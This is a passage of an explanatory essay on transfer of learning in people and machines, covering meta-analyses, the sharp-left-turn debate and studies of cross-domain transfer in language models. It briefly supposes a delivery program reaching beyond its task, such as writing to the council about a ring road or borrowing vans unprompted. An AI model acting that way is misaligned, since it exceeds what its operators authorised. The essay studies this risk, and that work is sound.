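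The corrections involve some judgment. When the test for publication bias found no clear evidence of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero, which pulls the average towards zero and makes the programmes look more alike. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this rule. Before any correction for publication bias, the average in the studies with active controls was only 0.04, and the programmes differed no more than would be expected by chance.

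An average effect of exactly zero is harder to establish. When Sala and colleagues pooled all 134 far-transfer samples with active controls, they found an average effect of 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. That is consistent with a tiny average benefit, but not with an average gain of five IQ points. The evidence on some programmes is also thin, with only three such samples for chess.

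Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy suggests a different objection, since they consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Sala and colleagues can reply that they looked for differences between programmes, populations and tests, and found almost none. Two of them, Gobet and Sala, add in *Cognitive training* that researchers often mistake chance variation for real differences. They repeat a textbook example in which a computer drew the results of 30 simulated studies at random around a single true correlation of 0.33 between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The strength of the link still seemed to depend on workers' age and the size of the organization.

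This reply covers only the dimensions on which the studies differ. For example, all the effects come from tests given immediately after training, so they can't show whether a benefit might appear years later.

It's also unclear what improves in near transfer. Working-memory training might increase the capacity of working memory, or it might just teach people how to do memory tests. Sala and colleagues favour the second explanation. They would expect an increase in capacity to improve scores on reasoning tests, because people with more working memory tend to reason better, but the training doesn't improve those scores.

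### Music, schooling and long familiarity

The sharpest criticism of these results comes from Bigand and Tillmann (2021), whose *Near and far transfer* reanalysed a later meta-analysis of music training by Sala and Gobet (2020). That meta-analysis had found an effect of 0.184 overall and 0.056 against active controls, but some of the active control groups had practised the skill being tested. In several studies, the control children practised recognizing and manipulating speech sounds while the others had music lessons, and then both groups took a test on speech sounds. This compares near transfer in the control group with far transfer in the music group, so an effect of zero might mean that music lessons worked as well as direct practice.

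Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 of the 254 effect sizes for this reason, and the overall effect rose to 0.208. It rose further, to 0.234, when they also removed studies without a test before training and seven unusually influential results. In the 21 unequal comparisons, the music groups did slightly worse than the control groups (−0.126), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Bigand and Tillmann's complaint about unequal comparisons seems right, and it makes the null result for music less secure. But the figure of 0.234 mixes active and passive control groups, so it may still include a placebo effect. Bigand and Tillmann reply that the type of control group no longer made a significant difference in their analysis. That is weak evidence against a placebo effect, because a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. The confidence interval for the unequal comparisons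 runs from −0.350 to 0.099, which is too wide to show that music lessons match direct practice. Bigand and Tillmann call for stricter experiments and conclude only that a causal effect can't be ruled out.

Schooling provides better evidence of broad gains. Sala and colleagues acknowledge that it appears to have a modest but fairly consistent effect on general cognitive ability, and cite a 2018 study by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob for the consistency. This makes them doubt shorter programmes, because if years of school have only a small effect, a few weeks of memory games are unlikely to have a larger one.

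But school is also more varied than memory games. Pupils read, calculate, argue and follow instructions in many subjects for a decade or more. A gain in intelligence scores could mean that this variety improves thinking in general, or that schoolwork and intelligence tests share many elements, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of sitting still with a puzzle. Either way, schooling is not an example of narrow training with broad effects.

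Another objection is that experiments like Gick and Holyoak's don't test analogy fairly. In *Surfaces and Essences*, Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander point out that participants spend perhaps twenty minutes with the story or method they are supposed to carry over, while in everyday life people draw analogies from things they have known for years. An economist who sees a long waiting list for nursery places may immediately think of a price that is too low. Hofstadter and Sander conclude that the experiments show only that people draw superficial analogies from things they have learned superficially.

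One student in Gick and Holyoak's first experiment fits this description fairly well. He said he thought of using converging rays by remembering an advertisement about repairing expensive light bulbs, in which lasers from several angles fuse the broken filament without harming the glass. He had also read the fortress story, so it's uncertain which gave him the idea. But if his account is right, he found a distant analogy without help from the experimenters.

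Hofstadter and Sander's objection applies more to noticing an analogy than to using it. Students who had just memorized the fortress story understood it well enough that 92 percent could apply it after a vague hint, though deeper familiarity might have brought it to mind without one. The objection also does little to support the idea that chess lessons help with other subjects, because long experience in a field can produce very specific knowledge. Sala and Gobet describe expert chess players as relying on tens of thousands of familiar configurations of pieces, few of which would help in a mathematics lesson.

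According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some researchers think transfer is very hard to find, while others think it is everywhere if one knows where to look. These views may be compatible, because people constantly use old knowledge in new situations, but practising one skill rarely improves their other skills.

### From people to machines

The training studies measure what a small amount of practice adds for people who already have general abilities. A child who starts chess lessons can already speak, count, plan an afternoon and guess what other people want. Evolution and years of varied experience produced those abilities, so experiments with chess lessons can't show whether narrow training could produce them in a system that starts without them.

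People also practice far less than AlphaZero did. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for seventy years would play about 256,000 games, less than 1 percent of the number AlphaZero played in training. Fine-tuning a language model on one task is more like giving a child chess lessons, because the model already has broad knowledge. But training changes a neural network differently than it changes a brain, so only experiments on language models can show whether their skills transfer as rarely as human skills do.

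Most of these studies also measure skill, whereas a cross-domain strategy depends on finding a means to a goal. Suppose a girl takes chess lessons for a year and her mathematics doesn't improve. She may still realize that she could win more games by humming while her opponent thinks. She knew before the lessons that humming is annoying, and they only gave her a reason to use that knowledge. Similarly, a language model could learn nothing from delivery data except how to plan routes, and still write to the council about the ring road. The absence of far transfer would make a model less likely to arrive at such a strategy by generalization, but it is little evidence about whether the model could find one by planning.

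The radiation experiments come closer to planning, since the students had a goal and needed a way to reach it. They support Matt's point that a system may know how to do something useful and still never consider it. They also suggest that a small hint might change this. If a language model is working with too few vans, for example, a column for vans on loan in the morning's data might be enough.

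The parcel company could measure this gap by running each shortage test twice, with and without a vague remark that something the program has learned about other depots may help. If the program borrowed vans only after the remark, that would suggest it had learned the strategy but didn't apply it without a prompt. The remark might also imply that borrowing is allowed, though, so the company would need a third version that gives permission without the hint.

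A low rate of noticing is less reassuring in a machine than in a student, because the machine may get many more attempts. Gick and Holyoak's students had one or two attempts at the problem, while a program trained by reinforcement learning may have millions. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 15 chance of producing the right idea, ten attempts would give about even odds of finding it at least once, and a hundred would make it almost certain. Real attempts by the same network are not independent, and the network will never produce an idea it can't represent. But it needs to produce a rare idea only once if training then rewards it.

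A modest form of Thorndike and Woodworth's prediction survives, which is that the skills a system gains from narrow training should help less on tasks that have less in common with that training. For example, a delivery program trained in a simulator should cope fairly well with a new suburb but be no better than an untrained network at persuading a council. This is some reason to doubt that practice at one task will by itself teach a system the skills for a strategy in a distant domain, but if the system already has those skills, it is no reason to expect that the system won't use them.

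## Can training from scratch on a narrow objective produce general ability?

People who answer yes usually point to natural selection. It favours genes only for the copies they leave, yet it produced a species that proves theorems and builds rockets. If training on a narrow score could likewise produce general ability in a chess program or a delivery program, starting from an untrained network would offer little protection against the program finding strategies outside its domain.

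Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used human evolution as an example in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Natural selection shaped our ancestors strictly for reproduction, yet their descendants landed on the Moon. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, adds that this did not take many generations of "killing off the least-successful rocket engineers". Yudkowsky treats working out what the world is like, and which actions change it, as close to a single skill. He argues that even a simple training process pushes towards this skill, because false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes him at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute.

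Both writers also claim that human goals failed to keep up with human abilities, since people now use contraception. That claim is about what a capable system would want. The human case proves that narrow training can make a system capable, but not that it is likely to, since natural selection applied the same criterion to millions of other species and none of them does mathematics.

### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

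The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a poor model of AI training. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system suddenly becomes capable in many fields at once.) Evolution involves one learning process inside another, in which animals learn throughout their lives and selection then slightly changes the mix of genes. In most species, what an animal has learned disappears when it dies.

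Human culture reduces this loss by passing some knowledge to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one update per generation. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The figures are rough because an update to a brain is hardly comparable to an update to a gene pool, but the conclusion holds as long as the gap is very large.

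AI developers have no comparable bottleneck to remove, because they use most of their computing power to train one large network rather than to breed millions of learners and delete each one. Pope also argues that human breadth came from people widening their own "training data" over many generations, including through science, rather than from a small change to the brain. On this account, selection for reproduction produced learners, who then learned rocket engineering from teachers, books and experiments.

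Byrnes agrees that the usual analogy is loose and suggests a closer one. He imagines a designer called Ev who writes the learning algorithm and innate drives of early humans, leaves, and comes back 100,000 years later. In this analogy, AI engineers are in Ev's position, and training a network corresponds to one human lifetime, not to evolution.

But Byrnes thinks Pope leaves out part of how knowledge grows. Besides passing ideas on, people judge which ones hold up and build on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. AlphaZero also improved without outside data, because its chess simulator could always determine who had won. People can judge ideas even where no such simulator exists, as in law or military strategy.

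This is a good objection to the idea that ability can only grow as fast as the supply of outside data, but it gives less reason to expect a narrow system to develop broad ability. AlphaZero's simulator provided unlimited practice, but only at chess. A system would need something like the mathematicians' general judgment before practice could extend its ability to other domains, and neither Byrnes nor Pope offers an example of a narrow environment producing such judgment.

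### A narrow objective is not a narrow environment

The number of surviving children, the result of a chess game and the share of parcels delivered on time are all single numbers, so they are about equally narrow as objectives. They differ in how many kinds of things can affect them.

An early human's reproductive success depended on finding food, making tools, predicting the weather, guessing what rivals intended and keeping allies. Selection for reproductive success alone therefore favoured improvement at all of these. Success in chess depends only on the position on the board. Human evolution is evidence about narrow rewards in rich environments, so it is more relevant to a program that learns from live deliveries or trading than to one that learns in a simulator.

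A rich environment isn't enough to produce general ability. Wasps and trees evolved on the same planet as humans, under the same selection for reproductive success, and didn't develop it. The learner must be able to use what the environment offers, and each small step towards a broad ability must improve the learner's results soon enough for evolution or training to keep that step.

Engineers often make training environments richer on purpose. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common methods: randomizing a simulator's details and generating new levels or scenes with a program. Both train agents on many related environments so that the agents can't rely on the quirks of one.

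### What networks learn from games

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of sixteen video games whose levels a program generates, and used it to measure how much variety an agent needs in training. Agents trained on a small set of levels did well on those levels and much worse on new levels of the same game. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. This is near transfer at best, since the rules and controls stayed the same.

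*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) measured transfer between different games. A network learned one or more Atari games, and its weights were then fixed. A second network learned a new game with access to the first network's internal signals. Over the course of training, it did better than a network without that access in eight of twelve new games and worse in two. Some benefit is unsurprising, because games share elements such as moving objects and a fixed screen. The second network still had to train on the new game before it could play.

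An AI system's skill can be uneven even within one game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by finding positions that KataGo misjudged, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. Thorndike and Woodworth found similar unevenness in people's estimates of area.

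### Adapting without further training

Recent work tests a more flexible kind of learner, one that uses in-context learning to adapt to a new task by processing examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence from Kirsch and colleagues (2023) that this ability can transfer across domains. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The transformer could then adapt to other simulated bodies and to balancing a pole on a cart.

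He and colleagues wanted to explain why this might work. They studied policy evaluation, which means estimating how much reward an agent will collect from a given state if it keeps behaving as it does now. Their transformer starts from a record of states and rewards and improves its estimate V in rounds:

V_new(*s*) = V(*s*) + α × Σ_*t* *b*_*t* κ(*s*_*t*, *s*), where *b*_*t* = *r*_*t* + γV(*s*_(*t*+1)) − V(*s*_*t*)

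The term *b*_*t* is the error at step *t*, which is the reward *r*_*t* plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current one. The function κ(*x*, *y*) = exp(*x*·*y*/δ) measures how similar two states are, so an error at one state corrects the estimates for similar states. α sets the size of the correction, and δ sets how sharply similarity varies. He and colleagues prove that one fixed set of weights can carry out this procedure for any record, with each layer performing one round.

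They then tried it on five tasks for a simulated robot arm. Models trained on any one of four tasks (picking up and placing an object, doing so around a wall, putting it on a shelf, and sliding a plate) generally gave good estimates on the other three. The one exception was models trained on picking and placing, which did well on plate sliding for most of training and then got worse, perhaps because they had adapted too closely to their own task. All the models failed at the fifth task, pressing a button, which needs a δ of 2.5, while the other four work with 10.

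This is weaker evidence for narrow training than it first appears, because He and colleagues wrote the transformer's weights by hand, and training adjusted only the size of each layer's correction. The designers therefore supplied the general procedure. The experiment shows that such a procedure can work in several domains, but not that training in one domain would produce it. It also covers only estimates of reward, not the choice of actions. Kirsch and colleagues' result bears more directly on the question, though balancing a pole and moving a robot's legs are both physical control problems.

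*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a model to predict the next state of a small grid world and found that it could combine familiar mechanisms in context more easily than it could learn a new one. Each training world had one unusual mechanism. On worlds that combined two, the model predicted the next state correctly 31.6 percent of the time with no examples from the new world and 69.3 percent of the time with 256 examples. It had more trouble with a new type of rule, a gate that blocks horizontal movement. Examples improved its overall accuracy, but it often predicted that an object would pass through the gate when the gate should have stopped it.

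### What theory can promise

The best-known mathematical result on moving between domains is a bound from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). It applies to rules that sort inputs into two classes. Suppose the parcel company trains a rule *h* in a city, S, to predict which parcels will be late, and then uses it in a rural district, T. Leaving out the terms for limited data, the bound is

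ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) are the shares of parcels that the rule gets wrong in the city and in the district. The distance *d* depends on which rules the learner could have chosen. Any two of these rules may disagree more often in one place than in the other, and the largest such gap between the city and the district, over all pairs, is ½*d*. If the parcels in the two places look alike, each pair disagrees about equally often in both, so the gap is small.

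The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of city and district error that any single rule can achieve. It is large when the same facts predict different outcomes in the two places. A forecast of snow might predict late parcels in the city but not in a district with good snowploughs, in which case no rule that relies on the forecast can suit both. With a city error of 4 percent, a gap of 10 points and a λ of 3 percent, the company could expect an error rate of at most 17 percent in the district.

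The company can estimate the gap without knowing which rural parcels arrived late, but it needs that information to estimate λ. A more serious problem is that a large neural network can represent so many rules that two of them could agree on every city parcel and disagree on every rural one. The gap would then be 100 points and the bound would be useless, even though the real error might be low. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it can never show that transfer will fail.

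The bound also covers much less than the question here. It assumes that both domains have the same kinds of inputs and answers, so it doesn't apply to moving from chess to Go or from routes to letters. It applies to one finished rule, not to a network that keeps learning. It also assumes that the rule's answers don't affect which inputs come next, but a program that acts changes its own situation. No bound of this type could rule out borrowing six vans, because that isn't a right or wrong answer to a question about parcels.

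### A narrow skill that needs broader training

If narrow training rarely produces broad ability, it may also fail to produce some narrow abilities. Michaud and colleagues studied this with an artificial task based on the parity of a set of bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Each input has 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit has its own set of four task bits, and the sets don't overlap. When one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of its four task bits. When all four are on, the correct answer is the parity of all sixteen. The network gets only inputs and correct answers, so it has to learn which bits matter.

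The sixteen-bit version is hard because identifying only some of the bits doesn't improve accuracy. Even a network that has identified fifteen of the sixteen does no better than a coin toss, since the last bit flips the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen bits from 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four. But a network that can already compute the four small parities only has to combine them. If they are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer to the large problem is 1, because an odd number of them are 1.

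Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the composite one, so only a fifth of the examples came from the composite task. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 had learned the composite task, typically after fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion examples.

The number of layers also mattered. The 27 successes came from networks with two hidden layers, while 19 networks with one hidden layer succeeded and took much longer. This fits the explanation that the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. But single-layer networks also benefited from the simpler tasks, so this can't be the full explanation.

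Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear whether real tasks show effects as strong. They point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. Parity is an extreme case because most practical skills reward partial success. A slightly better route usually gets a few more parcels delivered on time, so the delivery program can improve step by step. Long strategies outside its domain, such as getting the ring road reopened, look more like parity, because they may bring no gain until the last step. Even the broader training in the study consisted entirely of parity problems.

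The parity result gives developers a reason to train more broadly. If a valuable skill depends on simpler skills from outside the task, the practical way to get it is to train on those too, which leaves the system with abilities its task doesn't require. Developers could try to remove these extra abilities afterwards, an approach Michaud and colleagues also study.

### Can practice with abstract patterns help?

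In the parity experiment, the simple tasks were parts of the hard one. Other studies test whether early training helps even when it has no obvious connection to the later task.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, used very simple training data, generated by elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight cases and therefore 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. They trained a separate network, with the design of the early language model GPT-2, on each of many rules. They then froze each network's interior and trained only new input and output layers, on puzzles with coloured shapes and on predicting moves in chess games.

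Networks trained on rules that generate more complex patterns learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves more accurately. Some highly chaotic rules did worse, perhaps because their patterns are too close to random for a network to learn anything from them. So training on a rule that fits in eight bits can affect how well a network later predicts chess. The benefit on the puzzles was mainly speed, since most networks eventually reached nearly perfect accuracy, and no network could do either task until its new layers were trained on it.

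Several groups have tried a similar first stage for language models, called pre-pretraining because it comes before ordinary pretraining on text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained models on strings of brackets in which every bracket closes but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. A model with a billion parameters then reached the same prediction error as one trained only on text, using 33 percent fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. Random strings made models worse, so the structure mattered. Too much training on brackets also did harm.

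*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports larger savings from less algorithm-generated data. The researchers used the output of simple algorithms for only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of training. Their models then matched ordinary training with 55 percent of the original data for natural language, 67 percent for computer code and 86 percent for mathematics.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) also used automata, this time on a grid of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible values each. Each sequence follows a different rule, set by a small network with random weights, so the model has to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. After training on 164 million tokens of these sequences, models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters had 4 to 6 percent lower perplexity on ordinary text, code and mathematics. Perplexity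 is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the share solved within four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent.

If these gains are real, training on narrow, meaningless data can teach a model something broadly useful. Two later papers reach different conclusions about how real the gains are. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested larger models over longer training runs. Training first on brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.3 points in models with 3 billion parameters, over runs of up to 100 billion tokens. In models with 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 75.5 billion tokens,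 the average gain was 0.6 points. An equally long first stage on ordinary text had almost no effect.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found that training on automata improved perplexity by 5.4 percent. They then gave the networks smaller random starting values for the numbers that represent tokens. This alone improved the model without automata by 9.0 percent, and the difference between the models with and without automata disappeared. When every model had the same total computing budget, training partly on abstract data never beat training only on text, even when the same text had to be repeated many times. Abstract data did help when it was added to a very small amount of text, 50 or 100 million tokens, but with well-chosen starting values the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

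Stern and colleagues made the fairer comparison, because they looked for settings that suited the ordinary model too. Yamaguchi and colleagues used one scheme for the starting values throughout and ran most of their configurations only once. But Stern and colleagues' largest model had 881 million parameters, so they can't rule out a small benefit in the larger models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested. The two papers also use different measures, prediction error in one and mainly benchmark scores in the other. Most of this evidence is compatible with a gain of about one point. The saving of almost half the text that Jiang and colleagues report seems much less likely to hold as a general rule.

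Yamaguchi and colleagues also plausibly argue that the ability to find a particular item far back in the text carries over. Training on brackets improved this ability, which a model needs to match a closing bracket to its opening one. It did not reliably improve grammar, although Hu and colleagues had suggested it would. Predicting an automaton requires a similar ability, and training on it helped about as much. Training only to remove duplicates from a list, which a model can do without locating any earlier item, lowered scores by 7.2 points.

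Thorndike and Woodworth would have recognized looking back through a sequence as an identical element, though one so abstract that few people would have named it in advance. Because tasks can share elements this abstract, how different two tasks look is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other. But this skill falls far short of general ability. Every language model in these experiments still learned its language from text, and when Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the web pages in that text with code and mathematics, the average gain from training on brackets fell to 0.2 points.

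## Which skills carry over when a general model is trained on one domain?

Fine-tuning a language model on one domain can improve or worsen its performance in others. Researchers have studied this most closely with mathematics, which developers use heavily for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that do well at mathematics after further training. They compared each with the model it started from on three groups of benchmarks: mathematics; other reasoning, such as programming, science questions, planning and medical exams; and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following instructions about format.

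The training method predicted the results better than the model's size or family. Among the models listed individually, all nine that developers had trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning (RL) got better. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SFT, because seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions well. All six RL models started from versions without that tuning, so they had less of this ability to lose.

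In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues also trained copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a larger model wrote solutions, and the copy learned to reproduce those that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning (RL), the copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 after RL and fell to 21.1 after SFT on long solutions.

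A likely reason is that RL reinforces things the model already sometimes writes, whereas SFT makes it imitate text that another model wrote. Huan and colleagues measured how far training had shifted each copy's next-token predictions, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. On prompts that test instruction-following, the shift was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on short solutions. In a reply to a request for a resignation email, RL had changed the ranking of 14 tokens and SFT had changed 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematical solution.

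The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL runs. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network, so part of the damage may come from larger updates rather than from imitation itself.

### How much does the transferability index show?

Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with a transferability index. For each benchmark, they take the relative gain, (R_model − R_base) / R_base, where R_base is the score before training and R_model the score after it. A rise from 10 to 15 is thus a relative gain of 0.5. They average these gains over a group of benchmarks *g* to get ΔR_*g*, and divide by the average for mathematics:

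TI_*g* = 100 × ΔR_*g* / ΔR_math

An index of 100 means that the group gained as much as mathematics did, relative to its starting scores. A negative index means that it lost ground while mathematics improved. These are the figures for the RL model:

| Benchmark | Group | Before | After RL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 3.28 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 3.09 |
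| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 0.45 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 0.21 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | Little reasoning | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.82 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | Little reasoning | 35.7 | 40.7 | 0.14 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | Little reasoning | 67.7 | 74.0 | 0.09 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Little reasoning | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.01 |

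The average relative gain is about 1.76 for mathematics and 0.52 for the other group, which gives an index of 29.3 percent. CoQA accounts for 88 percent of the other group's total because the model started at 10, so a rise of 18 points counts as a relative gain of 1.82. Without CoQA, the index is 4.6 percent.

A model of this size should be able to answer more than a tenth of questions about a passage it is given, so the untrained model may have scored low because the scoring program rejected the form of its answers. If so, some of the gain came from learning to present answers in an accepted form.

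The index can also rank models oddly. It is −250 for the copy trained on short solutions and −41 for the copy trained on long ones, although the short-solution copy kept a higher average on tasks that need little reasoning (29.0 against 21.1). The index divides by the gain in mathematics, and the short-solution copy had barely improved there, so its losses look very large.

For other reasoning tasks, Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT on long solutions, but calculating it from the scores in the same table gives about 84 and 86. Both figures depend mostly on ACPBench, a planning benchmark where every trained copy's score rose from 10.7 to above 65. Guessing would score higher than 10.7 on most multiple-choice tests, so format may again explain part of the increase.

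The raw scores are more informative. RL on mathematics lowered none of the twelve scores. It raised GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.6 to 57.7, and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 29.7 to 40.6. SFT on long solutions helped almost as much with science, but it lowered the programming score to 21.9 and the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3. These results are decent evidence that a skill practised on mathematics can help with science and programming, though all three have a lot in common.

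### From puzzles and games to mathematics

Puzzles and games are a harder test, because they look less like the tasks they might help with. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of over 100 puzzle generators, each with a program that checks the answers. They used RL to train a model with 3 billion parameters on one category of puzzle at a time, then tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles, which require carrying out a procedure, raised the model's algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 percent and its geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2 percent. Training on logic puzzles raised its score on graph problems from 19.8 to 28.9 percent.

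Not every skill carried over. After training on either algebra or games, scores fell from 6.5 to about 4.2 percent on ARC, a test in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids.

Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, to 45.6 percent. But in a separate experiment, training on several games raised accuracy on a game left out of training only from 0 to 3.3 percent. Since training on games helped so little with another game, it is unlikely to have taught the model algebra. The model more likely learned something about how to work through a problem and give an answer, which helped on problems where it already had the knowledge.

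In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used RL on two simple games to train a model that reads both images and text. One game was Snake. In the other, the model saw two views of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After training on both games, the model's average score rose from 44.8 to 57.1 on geometry benchmarks and from 47.7 to 50.6 on broader mathematics benchmarks, although the training included no equations or worked solutions.

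The Snake training prompts included some mathematical advice, such as finding the nearest apple by Manhattan distance, which is the number of steps along the grid. When Xie and colleagues trained on Snake without this advice, the model's geometry score still rose from 44.8 to 50.1, but its mathematics score rose only from 47.7 to 48.0. The gain in geometry is therefore more convincing than the gain in mathematics.

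Training on Snake, which is played on a grid, helped more with questions about coordinates, while training on the rotation game helped more with questions about angles and lengths. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that practice on one task improves performance on another to the extent that the two share elements.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared games with the usual training material, mathematics and code. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three copies and the untrained model on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym. The untrained model answered 56.0 percent correctly. Training on code raised this to 59.0 percent, mathematics to 62.3 percent and games to 63.5 percent.

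Training on games yields a substantial gain over the untrained model, but its lead over training on mathematics is not robust. The 95 percent interval for that lead runs from 0.4 to 2.0 points and covers only the uncertainty from which problems were sampled. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each copy once, so another run might reverse the order. The order also depends on the limit on answer length. Mathematics training led at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and games led clearly only at about 32,000.

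Some of the gain may come from the model finishing more of its answers within the limit. Before training, 22.6 percent of answers ran into the longest limit, compared with 6.5 percent after training on games. Some scores didn't improve. The score on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.6 to 78.4, and the score on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes faults in real software, fell from 9.6 to 7.2, though that fall could be chance.

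*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers little evidence on whether training on games improves other skills. It tested 25 models on toy visual games and on real images that call for similar reasoning, and found a correlation of 0.935 between the two sets of scores. Models good at one were good at the other, as one would expect if some models are better at most things. When the researchers put a solved game in the prompt before a real-world question, fine-grained perception got worse in all four models they tried, while reasoning about constraints improved in several. One example in a prompt is much less than training, so the worse perception is only weak evidence against the other studies.

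### Learning to predict what an action will do

Predicting the consequences of actions matters more for cross-domain strategies than any other skill that might carry over, because planning depends on it. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action, such as what a terminal would print after a command. The model took no actions itself during this stage. They then tested it as an agent on tasks that take many steps.

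The model trained on prediction improved on all seven benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for an agent working at a command line, its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6. Three of the benchmarks came from domains absent from the prediction training, and the gains there were at least as large. Scores rose from 53.6 to 64.9 and from 39.8 to 49.4 on two tests of everyday digital work, and from 62.3 to 71.3 on a test of calling software functions.

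One example of how this could work is a task to set up a mailing list, in which the mail server kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would route a message before checking whether the recipient exists, and it kept changing the routing until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, and it solved the problem by adding the address to the table of recipients. Across Terminal-Bench tasks, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent.

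The training had a narrow objective, but its data covered seven domains, including web search, phones and desktop computers, so the results don't show that training on one domain helps in distant ones. They do suggest that a model can learn to predict consequences without acting and later use that skill to act. A developer who trains a model only to forecast, perhaps because forecasting seems safer than acting, may also be making it a better planner.

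### When training makes other skills worse

Agents can also lose skills. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four text environments and tested it in the others. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the model did worse outside its training environment than it had before training. In one case, training in the household raised success there from 25.8 to 73.0 percent but cut success in the shop from 34.4 to 15.2 percent.

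The losses were generally smaller when the training environment gave the agent more to read and required longer plans. After the same preparatory training, the laboratory caused the smallest losses, followed by Sokoban, the shop and the household. Household observations averaged 1,572 characters, about half the length of those in the other environments, and the shop required the shortest plans. Realism didn't matter much, since Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, caused smaller losses than the realistic household.

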